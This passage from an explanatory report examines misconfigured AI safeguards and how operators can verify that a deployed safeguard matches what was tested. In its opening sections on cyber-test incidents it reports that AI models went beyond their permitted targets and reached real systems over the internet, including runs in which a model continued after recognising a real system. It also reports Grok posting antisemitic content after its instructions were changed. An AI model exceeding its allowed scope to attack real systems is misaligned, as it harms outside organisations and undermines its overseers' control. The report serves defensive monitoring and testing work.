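| Irregular | Meant to be off, left on | Through the open connection | Almost certainly |
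| UK AISI | Deliberately on | Through the connection they were allowed to use | No, the connection was set as planned |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | Restricted | Through a previously unknown software flaw | Probably not, unless other protections had stopped them |

According to OpenAI's August 2026 account, AISI left internet access on and disabled the model's cyber classifiers to make its test closer to a real attacker's conditions. It told the models which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. Models from OpenAI and another developer still went beyond the test in 19 recorded events. AISI thinks this may be partly because nobody told the models what they could and could not do on the open internet.

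That result casts some doubt on one of Anthropic's suggested remedies. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly explained which systems they could attack. AISI's instructions explained much of this and its models still went out of bounds, although the instructions left out the rules on internet use.

AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Irregular, whose fault lasted for months. AISI's test started on 25 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison is rough because the models behaved differently, but it shows the value of monitoring that still works when isolation fails.

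How much a second layer adds depends partly on whether the two layers fail independently. Suppose testers accidentally leave the connection open in 1% of set-ups, and a separate alarm for outside connections fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.1% of set-ups (0.01 × 0.10). But if the same hurried engineer configures both, the alarm might fail in half of the cases where the connection is open, so both failures would occur in 0.5% of set-ups. Time pressure of the kind Lahav described could weaken several layers at once.

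Lahav's explanation and OpenAI's advice are therefore compatible. Irregular could have prevented its own incidents by applying isolation correctly, and OpenAI's advice covers tests in which isolation fails even when applied correctly. Irregular itself says that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind for now, but that this may change as models become more capable.

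### Grok's changed instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement on 12 July, xAI said the cause was an update to the software around the model, not the underlying language model. It said the update had activated outdated code for 16 hours. This code contained instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts.

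Outsiders could confirm some of this. Anyone on X could see the posts before xAI deleted them. xAI had also been publishing Grok's system prompt on GitHub since May 2025, and GitHub keeps a history of every edit. The history showed that xAI had added a line a few days before the incident telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on the day of the offensive posts.

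But this was not one of the lines xAI quoted in its statement. The public record therefore supports the general claim that xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions. It does not show that the instructions xAI blamed were running, that they ran for 16 hours, or that the model had stayed the same.

xAI's explanation is plausible, given that replacing three sentences of a system prompt changed one model's behaviour by 57 percentage points in Cartagena and Teixeira's test. A researcher with access to the same version of Grok could check the explanation by sending the model identical posts with and without the quoted lines. If it gave extremist answers only with those lines, that would be strong evidence for xAI's account. The test would not cover any other software that shaped Grok's replies on X.

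Even if xAI's account is completely accurate, it does not rule out a weakness in the model. The quoted instructions called for bluntness and a matching tone, not praise of Hitler. A model with strong safety training should be able to follow them without going that far. The changed instructions may therefore have triggered the posts only because the model's safety training was weak.

xAI had also given a similar explanation two months earlier. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt. It promised a review process for prompt changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. In July, another change to the instructions reached the public and, by xAI's own account, stayed active for 16 hours. Perhaps the new review did not cover this part of the code, or perhaps it did and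 the reviewers missed the problem. Either way, a second failure of this kind so soon after the first suggests that xAI's process for making changes was at fault as well as the particular update.

### When misconfiguration is an excuse

An organization can benefit from blaming misconfiguration even when the explanation is accurate, because it suggests that the product is sound and only a setting needs correcting. xAI published its statement three days after launching a new version of Grok, when it had good reason to say that the problem lay outside the model. Anthropic, which sells models, describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). NEDA's complaint about Cass's upgrade, even if it is justified, draws attention away from NEDA's own decision to promote Tessa as it closed the helpline.

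An explanation can be true even if a company has a motive for giving it, and the company's other disclosures can help readers judge it. Anthropic published evidence that weakens its own account, including the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system. It also said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Lahav admitted a mistake by his own company, which is more believable than blaming somebody else. But he also said the problem was "very straightforward" to fix and that the fix took less than a day, which makes the mistake fairly easy to admit. Bloomberg noted that he had disclosed few technical details, so outsiders can't check how simple the fix was.

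The strongest reason to look beyond the setting is that designers know people make mistakes all the time. A supplier updates its software, an engineer in a hurry leaves a connection open, or a colleague reuses old code. If one such mistake is enough to cause serious harm and nobody notices for weeks, the safeguard also has a design problem. The original split between design failure and implementation failure is less useful here, because the design should have allowed for ordinary implementation errors.

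Tessa's safety depended on fixed answers, but Cass, the company running it, could replace them without approval from the researchers or NEDA. Requiring someone to send a few dozen test messages to each new version before its release would have made the mistake much easier to catch.

One reasonable objection is that no safeguard can survive every error, and each extra layer costs money and adds settings that someone can get wrong. Irregular points out that its tests are full of simulated attacks, so ordinary monitoring software flags almost everything the models do. It compares finding a real problem among those flags to finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack". An operator could spend a lot on monitoring and still miss the one attack on a real target.

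This objection is strong for tests that allow internet access but much weaker for tests that were supposed to have none. In an isolated test, any successful connection to the outside is a fault, whatever the model does with it. An alarm for such connections would have been a simple check on the setting that was wrong, and it would not have had to distinguish a real attack from a simulated one.

One fair way to decide is to ask whether the designers could, with reasonable effort, have made the error harmless or at least quickly visible. They probably could have in both the Tessa case and the Irregular tests. Grok is harder to judge because xAI has not explained how the update passed its review.

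### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Public cases cannot show how often wrong settings cause AI safeguards to fail, partly because so many failures never become public. Tessa's failure became public because Maxwell happened to test it and post about it. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

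It is also unclear what to count as one failure. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue, although the developers disclosed them separately over seven weeks. Irregular traces that issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The same events could therefore count as one configuration error or as separate incidents for four developers, including three incidents and six runs for Anthropic alone.

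A rate also needs a denominator, the number of cases in which the same failure could have occurred. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But the review covered all runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many had an open connection. The risk in runs with an open connection could be far higher.

| Runs with an open connection | Share of them that led to a break-in |
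|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 6% |

None of these percentages would measure how often testers leave a connection open. One wrong setting can affect thousands of runs, so estimating the rate of configuration errors would require counting separate set-ups, including correct ones. Irregular's own figure of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations has the same limitation.

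The missing denominator matters for Tessa as well. Cass added generative AI to all its products, according to Futurism, but the public controversy was about only one of them. Tessa may make the upgrade look more dangerous than it usually was if the other products worked well, or understate the problem if they gave bad advice that nobody reported. In 2023, Sharp, Torous and West asked whether other groups of patients were at risk if the same AI supported other health services.

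Counting the causes that companies announce would not reliably show what share of failures come from configuration either. Companies that prefer to blame a setting would inflate that share, but operators that never compare their settings with the tested ones may lower it by blaming the model for their own configuration faults. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A credible estimate would need a sample of deployed products chosen before anyone knew which of them had failed.

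## How can one tell whether a deployed measure still matches the one that was tested?

An operator can check a safeguard by recording the tested configuration, comparing it with the running one, sending known test requests along every live route, examining what happens in real use, and repeating these checks after each change. The early steps take little effort and can reveal the worst faults, such as a route with no filter. Measuring a small decline in the safeguard's performance takes hundreds of test requests, and finding out whether a monitor's alerts change what people do may require a trial.

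### What to record

This invented record compares the furniture shop's chatbot on the day of its test with the same chatbot seven months later.

| Field | Tested on 2 March | Running on 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version A | Version A |
| System prompt | Version 12, full text stored | Version 14 |
| Filter | Classifier 2.1, blocks medium severity and above | Same on the website, label only in the messaging app |
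| Routes | Website, messaging app | Website, messaging app, email replies |
| Text checked | Customers' messages, answers, retrieved pages | Customers' messages, answers |
| Timing | Checks each piece of an answer before showing it | Same |
| Alerts | Two people read every alert within a day | One person, no time limit |
| Test requests and grader | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, grader's version and instructions stored | Not yet repeated |
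| Result | Blocked 95% of harmful and 1% of harmless requests | Unknown |
| Last change | None | 14 September, with the developer's name and reason |

Five settings differ, but not every difference is a fault. The new system prompt may only have updated the delivery times. The email route is more worrying because it did not exist in March, so the 95% result does not cover it. If the provider won't disclose the configuration behind its published score, the shop can run its own test and use the result as the baseline.

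A clinical trial in Kenya shows how specific a record of the tested configuration can be. The trial tested AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes with a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) lists the model and its release (GPT-4o, May 2025), the temperature (0.1) and the maximum answer length (1,024 tokens). The team also kept every version of the prompt that set the alert colours. Even in this closely supervised trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, affecting 45 visits before the team corrected it.

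*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the model version so that it can't change during a study, and treating the result as evidence about one specific configuration. These guidelines are for trials in which people use AI, but the advice suits safeguards equally well. Operators can't always follow it, because a provider may retire the version they tested. They can then at least record the date of the switch and treat the old result as out of date.

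### What automated checks of settings miss

Comparing settings by hand is slow, so some companies sell software that does it. *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* describes one such check, from the cloud monitoring company Datadog. Software calls a Bedrock agent through an *alias*, a name that points to one fixed version of the agent, and each version has its own guardrail settings. The shop's website and messaging app could therefore use the same agent through two aliases with different protection. Datadog's check verifies that every alias points to a version that blocks prompt attacks at high sensitivity in both text and images.

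A program can repeat this check every day and would catch a filter left in label-only mode. But it compares the settings with a general standard, not with the configuration the operator tested. If the shop tested its filter at medium sensitivity and a developer later moved it to high, the check would pass, even though the filter might now block many more ordinary customers.

The check also covers only stored settings. Such checks are good at finding wrong values and wrong actions but poor at finding missing connections. If the developer of a new messaging app bypassed the agent and called the model directly, the check would have no alias to examine. It also would not detect that documents reach a filter without the markers the filter needs, that the provider has replaced the classifier behind an unchanged setting, or that nobody has opened an alert since August.

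The shop can find out whether messages are skipping the filter by comparing counts. If the filter returns a score for every message, the number of scores should equal the number of messages. If the shop answered 10,000 messages on Monday but has only 8,000 scores, 2,000 messages skipped the filter. The shop can detect this without guessing in advance which route is broken. The count can't show whether the filter received the text in the right form, so the shop also has to send test requests.

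### How many test requests to send

A *probe* is a test request for which the tester already knows the right outcome. The shop should send probes through the website, the app and email, as a customer would, and record what appears on the screen. It should also record which part of the system stopped each harmful probe. If the model refuses the probes, a disconnected filter can go unnoticed until someone sends a harmful request that the model accepts. Some probes should be harmless, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

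The number of probes depends on the question:

| Question | Harmful probes needed |
|---|---|
| Is the filter connected to this route at all? | About 3 |
| Do fewer than about 1% of harmful requests get through? | 300, with no failures |
| Has the block rate fallen from 95% to 90%? | About 435 in each configuration |

Three probes are enough for the first question because a missing filter makes such a large difference. If a working filter misses 5% of harmful requests, it will miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³).

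For the second question, if 1% of harmful requests got through, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 probes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the filter blocks all 300, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of probes gives roughly the same limit. One failure in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. This test suits severe categories in which the shop expects almost no failures, since a filter that normally blocks 95% of harmful requests would miss about 15 of the 300.

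The third question needs the most probes because the two rates are close together. With 435 probes in each group, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 95% to 90% (the test's *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (its *significance level*). With only 50 in each group, it would expect two or three failures before and five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shop needs fewer probes if it sends the same ones through both configurations. About 160 would be enough if 5% of them went from being blocked to getting through and no other verdicts changed. It would need more if some verdicts also changed in the other direction, as they did when Kaya compressed models.

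The shop also has to report the results by route. Suppose that it has ten routes with equal traffic and sends 100 harmful probes along each. Nine routes have a working filter that blocks 95% of the probes, and the tenth has no filter, so it blocks none. The pooled block rate is 85.5%, which could be mistaken for a moderate decline on every route. An engineer who saw only that figure might lower the threshold on all ten routes, which would do nothing for the one without a filter.

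The 1% limit has the same weakness. If the shop spreads its 300 probes evenly over ten routes and sees no failures, the limit applies to the routes combined. Each route has had only 30 probes, so its own failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

These figures also assume that the probes resemble the requests customers send. The shop learns much less from 300 rewordings of one request than from 300 different requests. Invented requests can also look artificial. In Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, clinicians reviewed transcripts of medical visits without knowing which were real. They identified 86% of the synthetic ones, often because the speakers were too polished and never interrupted each other. If people can detect synthetic text, a model might also detect that it is being tested. The shop could reduce this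 risk by basing its probes on real messages with the personal details removed.

### Why comparisons need the same grader

When testers have to judge whether hundreds of answers are harmful, they often use another language model, called the *grader*. A change in the grader can then look like a change in the safeguard.

For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions, which all defined harm the same way. The table shows the lowest and highest share of answers it judged harmful.

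| Model that wrote the answers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Seemingly trivial changes to the wording of a grading prompt can change the result. The grader judged 20.3% of DeepSeek's answers harmful when told to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when told to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". An operator that made minor edits to its grading prompt between two tests could wrongly conclude that its safeguard had failed, or that a real failure had gone away.

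The study does not show which version was right, because Zhang had no human verdicts to compare them with. The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between versions, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful, while the rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points. The grader found no harmful answers to harassment requests under any version, so the lack of variation there is little evidence that its verdicts on harassment are reliable.

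Replacing the grader can matter as much as rewording its instructions. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, gave two graders the same 190 answers and the same instructions. GPT-4o judged that the model had complied with the harmful request in 12.1% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%. In all 14 cases where they disagreed about compliance, GPT-4o reported it and GPT-5.2 did not.

The shop should store the grader's version, its full instructions and the answers it judged. If the provider later retires the grader, the shop can have a new one judge the old answers again and compare both configurations on the same scale. If the shop kept only the old percentage, it would have to repeat the first test, which may no longer be possible.

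Even with a single grader, the size of a difference can be wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study of AI Consult. Doctors who reviewed the visits found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, while GPT-4.1 graded the visits and found 22% fewer. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the answers.

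### Switching parts off to find the essential ones

An operator that wants to change or remove part of a safeguard first needs to know whether that part is essential. It can find out by switching parts off in a test copy of the product and sending the same probes each time. Suppose the shop's chatbot has an input filter and an output filter, and the shop sends 1,000 harmful requests through each configuration.

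| Input filter | Output filter | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 20 |
| Off | On | 30 |
| On | Off | 35 |
| Off | Off | 400 |

Removing the input filter alone lets through only 10 more requests, and removing the output filter alone lets through only 15 more. A manager who saw just the first three rows might decide that neither filter is worth keeping and remove both, which would let through 380 more requests.

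Each filter looks dispensable because the other catches most of what it would have caught. The input filter stops 10 requests that would otherwise get through when the output filter is on, but 365 when the output filter is off. The shop therefore needs at least one filter, and the second adds a modest improvement and a backup if the first fails. A test that removes only one part at a time can't show this.

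The four results also show how much the filters' weaknesses overlap. With both filters off, the model refuses 600 requests and answers 400. The input filter alone misses 35 of those 400 (8.75%), and the output filter alone misses 30 (7.5%). If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only about three of the same requests (400 × 0.0875 × 0.075). They both miss 20, so many of the requests that get past one filter also get past the other. A third filter of the same kind would probably add little, and the shop might gain more from a different kind of protection, such as limiting what the chatbot can look up.

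Testing every combination soon takes too much work, because each added part doubles the number of combinations. Two parts have four, five have 32 and ten have 1,024. The operator can reduce the work by focusing on parts that do similar jobs, since those are the most likely to compensate when one is missing or fails. Detecting small differences also takes large samples. If the shop used different requests for each arrangement, it would need about 3,800 requests per arrangement to reliably tell a 2% failure rate from a 3% one, although far fewer would reveal the jump to 40%.

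A part can also be useful only in combination. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a trial of a program that searched health records for signs of dementia. Doctors who had the program newly diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients, against 12.4% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the group that combined the program with a questionnaire for patients, the figure was 15.4%, a significant improvement. Someone who had tested only the program would have rejected it. But none of the trial's three groups used the questionnaire alone, so the questionnaire might have produced the whole improvement. A fourth group using only the questionnaire would have settled this, as the fourth row does in the shop's test.

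### What happens in real use

Probes only show how a safeguard handles requests that the tester thought of, so the operator also has to look at real conversations. A random sample would contain very few harmful messages, so reviewers should also read messages that scored just below the filter's threshold, conversations that led to complaints, and some of the messages that the filter blocked. For a monitor, they also have to check what staff did about each alert. The value of the alerts depends on how many are correct and how many the staff can read.

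A *process evaluation* documents how people delivered a programme and compares that with the plan. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* explains how to do one for an AI tool. The evaluator first writes down what each person must do for the tool to work, including people who never use it. For example, an AI tool might help midwives identify high-risk pregnancies, but it will save few lives if the nearest hospital has no room for the women they refer. The evaluator then uses records, observation and interviews to find the step where the plan fails.

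IDinsight wants organisations to fix these problems before they pay for a trial of the tool's effect, so that nobody blames the AI for poor delivery. This is sensible for a tool that hardly anyone uses, but a trial that begins only after everything runs smoothly may overstate what an ordinary operator would achieve.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, first released AI Consult as a button that clinicians could press for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in only 21.7% of 258,106 visits, although use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Clinicians rated about a third of its answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The ratings could not reveal the low use because they came only from visits in which a clinician had pressed the button. Interviews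 showed that clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, which may be when an overconfident clinician most needs a warning.

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications on tools meant to help developers build AI responsibly. Most of the evaluations tested whether people found the tools easy to use, and few tested whether the tools changed how people developed AI.

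Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically in the background. Testing revealed that acknowledging one red alert could now trigger another check and start a cycle of unwanted pop-ups. Penda fixed this and loosened the rules for red alerts about incomplete patient histories, which had been appearing too often. Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and fewer treatment errors. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, and both companies had an interest in a good result.

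### Trials that measure effect and delivery together

The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show a benefit for patients, though it could not rule out a modest one. The researchers had optimistically planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate.

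The trial also measured delivery. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert.

| Experts' review of 1,000 red alerts | Cases |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it in part | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision to follow it or not was justified | 284 |

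The advice was usually good, but clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases, so implementation was probably part of the reason the tool had no clear effect. Without these figures, a reader might blame the model. However, the figures do not prove that patients would have done better if clinicians had followed more of the advice. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but few patients in either group had a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement.

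A *hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial* measures effect and delivery together. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, distinguishes three types. Type 1 mainly tests whether the measure works, type 3 mainly tests a way of putting it into use, and type 2 gives both aims equal weight. The AI Consult trial is closest to type 1. If a provider copied the Kenyan schools trial by setting up the filter for a random half of its new customers, it would be running a type 3 trial.

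Data on how a measure was delivered can explain otherwise puzzling results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes an AI system that found many more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice. However, the quality of care did not improve significantly, and clinicians had accepted few of the system's alerts, a problem that a better classifier would not have solved.

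Most operators are too small to run trials like these. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose a shared service in which researchers would observe large panels of people using commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. This could show many operators how people are likely to use a product, but each operator would still need its own probes to check details of its setup, such as whether a shop's filter is connected to its messaging app.

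### When to test again

Every change to the model, system prompt, filter, routes or review staff can make an earlier test result out of date. One example of regular retesting is Hyperscribe, an AI agent that turns recorded medical visits into patient chart entries. Shah and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes it, tested seven versions on the same 823 cases before release, using scoring criteria that clinicians had written.

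The first four versions, including three with changes to the prompts or the structure of the output, had median scores between 83% and 84%. The fifth used newer underlying models and scored about 95%. The change of model therefore seems to have mattered far more than the engineers' earlier edits. This change improved the score, but a supplier's update could also make a product worse, and an operator that retests only after its own edits could miss the most important change.

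Retesting was fairly cheap once the criteria existed. Testing each version cost about $3,600 in computing, while writing and checking the criteria took clinicians 919 hours. The share of user comments describing errors also fell, from 79% to 30% over three months. This is weaker evidence, because there were only 107 comments and annoyed users may have stopped writing.

The shop could send three harmful probes along each of its ten routes every day and investigate a route if all three get through. With a filter that blocks 95% of harmful probes, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every two years. The shop could run the full comparison, with hundreds of probes, only for a new model, filter or language, or for major edits to the system prompt. A regular review of transcripts, like the one Tessa's researchers carried out, would help catch changes that nobody announced.

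A fixed set of test requests becomes less useful over time. Engineers who see the same failures repeatedly may fix only those failures without improving the safeguard in general, and users find new ways around it. The operator can keep some test requests hidden from its engineers and regularly add new ones based on recent incidents. It should report results for the new requests separately from those for the original set, since otherwise harder requests could make it look as if the safeguard had weakened.

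## Who should be responsible for how a safeguard is set?

A provider should be responsible for a safeguard's defaults and the range of settings it offers. An operator should be responsible for the changes it makes and for whether the safeguard covers its whole product. Each company would then be responsible for the mistakes it can most easily prevent. This still leaves gaps, because neither company sees the whole configuration and operators often gain by loosening a filter. The European Union's AI Act divides duties in a similar way, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties don't apply before December 2027.

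### What the provider and the operator know

The provider knows which configuration it tested, how the error rates change with the threshold, and which attacks its other customers have faced. An operator such as the furniture shop can't work out from its own records how many harmful requests its filter would miss at another threshold. But the operator knows who its users are, which routes their messages take and who reads the alerts. The provider can't see, for example, that the shop has put a lenient filter meant for its own staff on a website that children use.

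Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that connects products from several suppliers. One product scores each patient's risk before surgery. A ward monitor from another supplier uses that score to set its alert threshold, which is tighter for high-risk patients. If the first supplier recalibrates its score on newer patients, the monitor may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The monitor's supplier may not know about the update. The hospital knows that the two products are connected, but it may not have the data to notice the problem.

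Providers often leave the final judgment to operators. Microsoft makes Azure customers responsible for ensuring that their applications comply with its code of conduct, and advises them to measure a filter's effect after adding it. That is sensible advice, but a small shop is unlikely to have a thousand harmful test requests to measure with. Some operators also assume that the vendor is responsible. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares companies for the AI Act describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception among them, but one consultant's experience with clients does not show how common the belief is.

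American bank regulators addressed the same problem in 2011 with guidance that makes a bank responsible for the risk that a model it uses is wrong or misused, even if another company built the model. The guidance also requires people independent of the model's owners to check it. Small banks can do less of this work, but they still have to do some. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, uses this and examples from eight other industries to argue that every organisation using AI needs its own safety expertise. The argument is strong for banks and hospitals but weaker for a furniture shop, which has no specialist staff and no regulator checking its chatbot. It is more realistic for the provider to do the technical testing and for the shop to tell the provider about its users, routes and reviewers.

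### Six ways to divide the responsibility

| Method | What it prevents | What it costs | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protections | Operators switching off filters for the worst content | Some lawful work becomes impossible | Operators with unusual needs, and their users |
| Safe defaults | Faults at operators that never open the settings | More wrongly blocked messages | Ordinary users, and the provider's support staff |
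| Permission to weaken a filter | Casual loosening | Reviews and delays | The provider's reviewers and honest applicants |
| Documented instructions | Mistakes by operators that read them | Testing and describing each setting | Mostly the provider |
| Contractual duties | Changes that one company makes without telling the other | Negotiation and legal advice | Both companies, though small ones usually have to accept standard terms |
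| Audits of the running system | Faults that have crept in since the test | Test requests, staff time and access to conversations | Whoever pays the auditor, and users who lose some privacy |

Fixed protections suit content that almost no honest operator needs, such as material that endangers children, which Gemini always blocks. Their main weakness is that the provider has to choose one setting that works for every customer.

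Defaults, permissions and instructions mostly concern the settings page, so they do little about a missing connection. An audit that sends test requests through the live product is more likely to find one.

Requiring operators to get permission before changing a safeguard's settings works only if someone checks their requests, since approving every request only adds paperwork. But a provider that rejects too many may drive operators to a less careful competitor, or to a model they can run themselves with no filter.

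A contract can require one company to warn the other before it changes how a chatbot composes its answers, which would have settled much of the dispute over Tessa. Contracts are harder to use when many companies contribute to one product. *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the company selling a high-risk system may be unable to identify all its suppliers, let alone sign a contract with each. CERRE suggests that each company pass information to those it deals with directly. This is practical, but warnings can get lost on the way. If five companies must forward a warning in turn and each has a 90% chance of doing so, it gets through only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

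### Doctors, lawyers and novelists

Operators sometimes have good reasons to loosen a filter. A poison-information service has to discuss lethal doses. A criminal lawyer may need a summary of threatening messages or a victim's account of an assault, and a crime novelist needs to write a convincing murder. A filter built for the general public could block all of these.

Suppose doctors send a poison service 1,000 questions a day, and a strict filter wrongly blocks 100 of them. At the furniture shop, the same filter blocks only one in every 1,000 harmless messages, a hundredth of the rate. The filter also probably prevents less harm at the poison service, because the service checks that its users are doctors. A single threshold for both operators would be either too strict for the doctors or too loose for the shop.

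The European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear that the ban does not cover medical uses such as mammograms and anatomical simulations if the person shown has consented. Without this exception, the ban could have interfered with patients' treatment.

The main objection to this freedom is that any operator can claim to serve doctors, and a provider can't easily check. People can also disguise a request for dangerous instructions as a request for fiction. But operators rarely need to loosen every safeguard. The novelist's service could relax its violence filter and still block working instructions for weapons, since a convincing scene seldom needs them. The poison service could relax one category for signed-in doctors and keep the settings on its public website unchanged.

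The provider should also let operators apply for such an exception. In December 2025, new Azure customers could not switch off the main filters without approval, and that rule would have applied equally to a new poison control service. The rule prevented some reckless changes, but it would also have done some harm to patients and doctors.

### What "secure by default" can teach AI providers

Software companies used to leave much of the work of securing a product to customers, who had to change a standard password or switch on a protection. In 2023, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and nine other agencies published guidance asking manufacturers to do more of this work. A product is *secure by default* if customers don't have to take extra steps to make it safe. According to National Law Review's summary, the first of the guidance's three core principles is that the burden of security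 should not fall only on the customer.

The guidance also proposes replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides". According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design*, a loosening guide explains which protections customers can relax and the risks of doing so. For an AI filter, an entry might read: "In our test, moving this threshold from medium to high reduced wrongly blocked messages from 10 to 4 per 1,000 and increased missed harmful requests from 50 to 180 per 1,000." An operator could weigh that trade-off much better with this information than with an unlabelled slider.

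The support of ten agencies shows that many experts agree with the principle, but not that changed defaults reduced misconfiguration. Researchers could measure this by comparing customers who joined shortly before a default changed with those who joined shortly after. If 40% of the earlier group had a protection off, compared with only 10% of the later group, the new default would be the most likely reason, provided the groups were otherwise similar. The researchers would also have to ask why the 10% switched it off, because some might have had a good reason. They should check again after a few months, in case customers kept the protection on only until it first caused trouble.

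The comparison with computer security is limited because removing a default password barely inconveniences honest customers, while a strict content filter blocks some of their messages every day. The strictest default may therefore protect fewer people than a moderate one if more operators turn it off. This invented example illustrates the effect with 1,000 operators that receive equal numbers of harmful requests.

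| Default | Blocks when on | Operators that switch it off | Harmful requests blocked across all operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 300 | 66.5% |
| Moderate | 85% | 50 | about 81% |

A provider that tested only the filter would choose the strict default. It would have to count how many operators switch off each version to find the better default.

The guidance also recommends supplying good audit logs at no extra charge, which providers could apply more directly. Recording who changed a filter, when, and from what value costs little and does not block anyone's messages.

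### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. These categories do not exactly match what people ordinarily mean by provider and operator. The furniture shop did not develop its chatbot's model, but if it builds the chatbot and runs it under its own name, the law may treat it as the chatbot's provider. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, makes finer distinctions, between companies that develop a model, those that fine-tune it, those that build it into a product and those that deploy the product.

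The duties most relevant to configuration apply only to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
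| Products, and their safety components, that need an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for the first group would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. A chatbot that answers questions about sofas belongs to neither group, so these rules don't cover the filter settings on most customer-service chatbots. Separate transparency duties for certain AI systems have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* explain.

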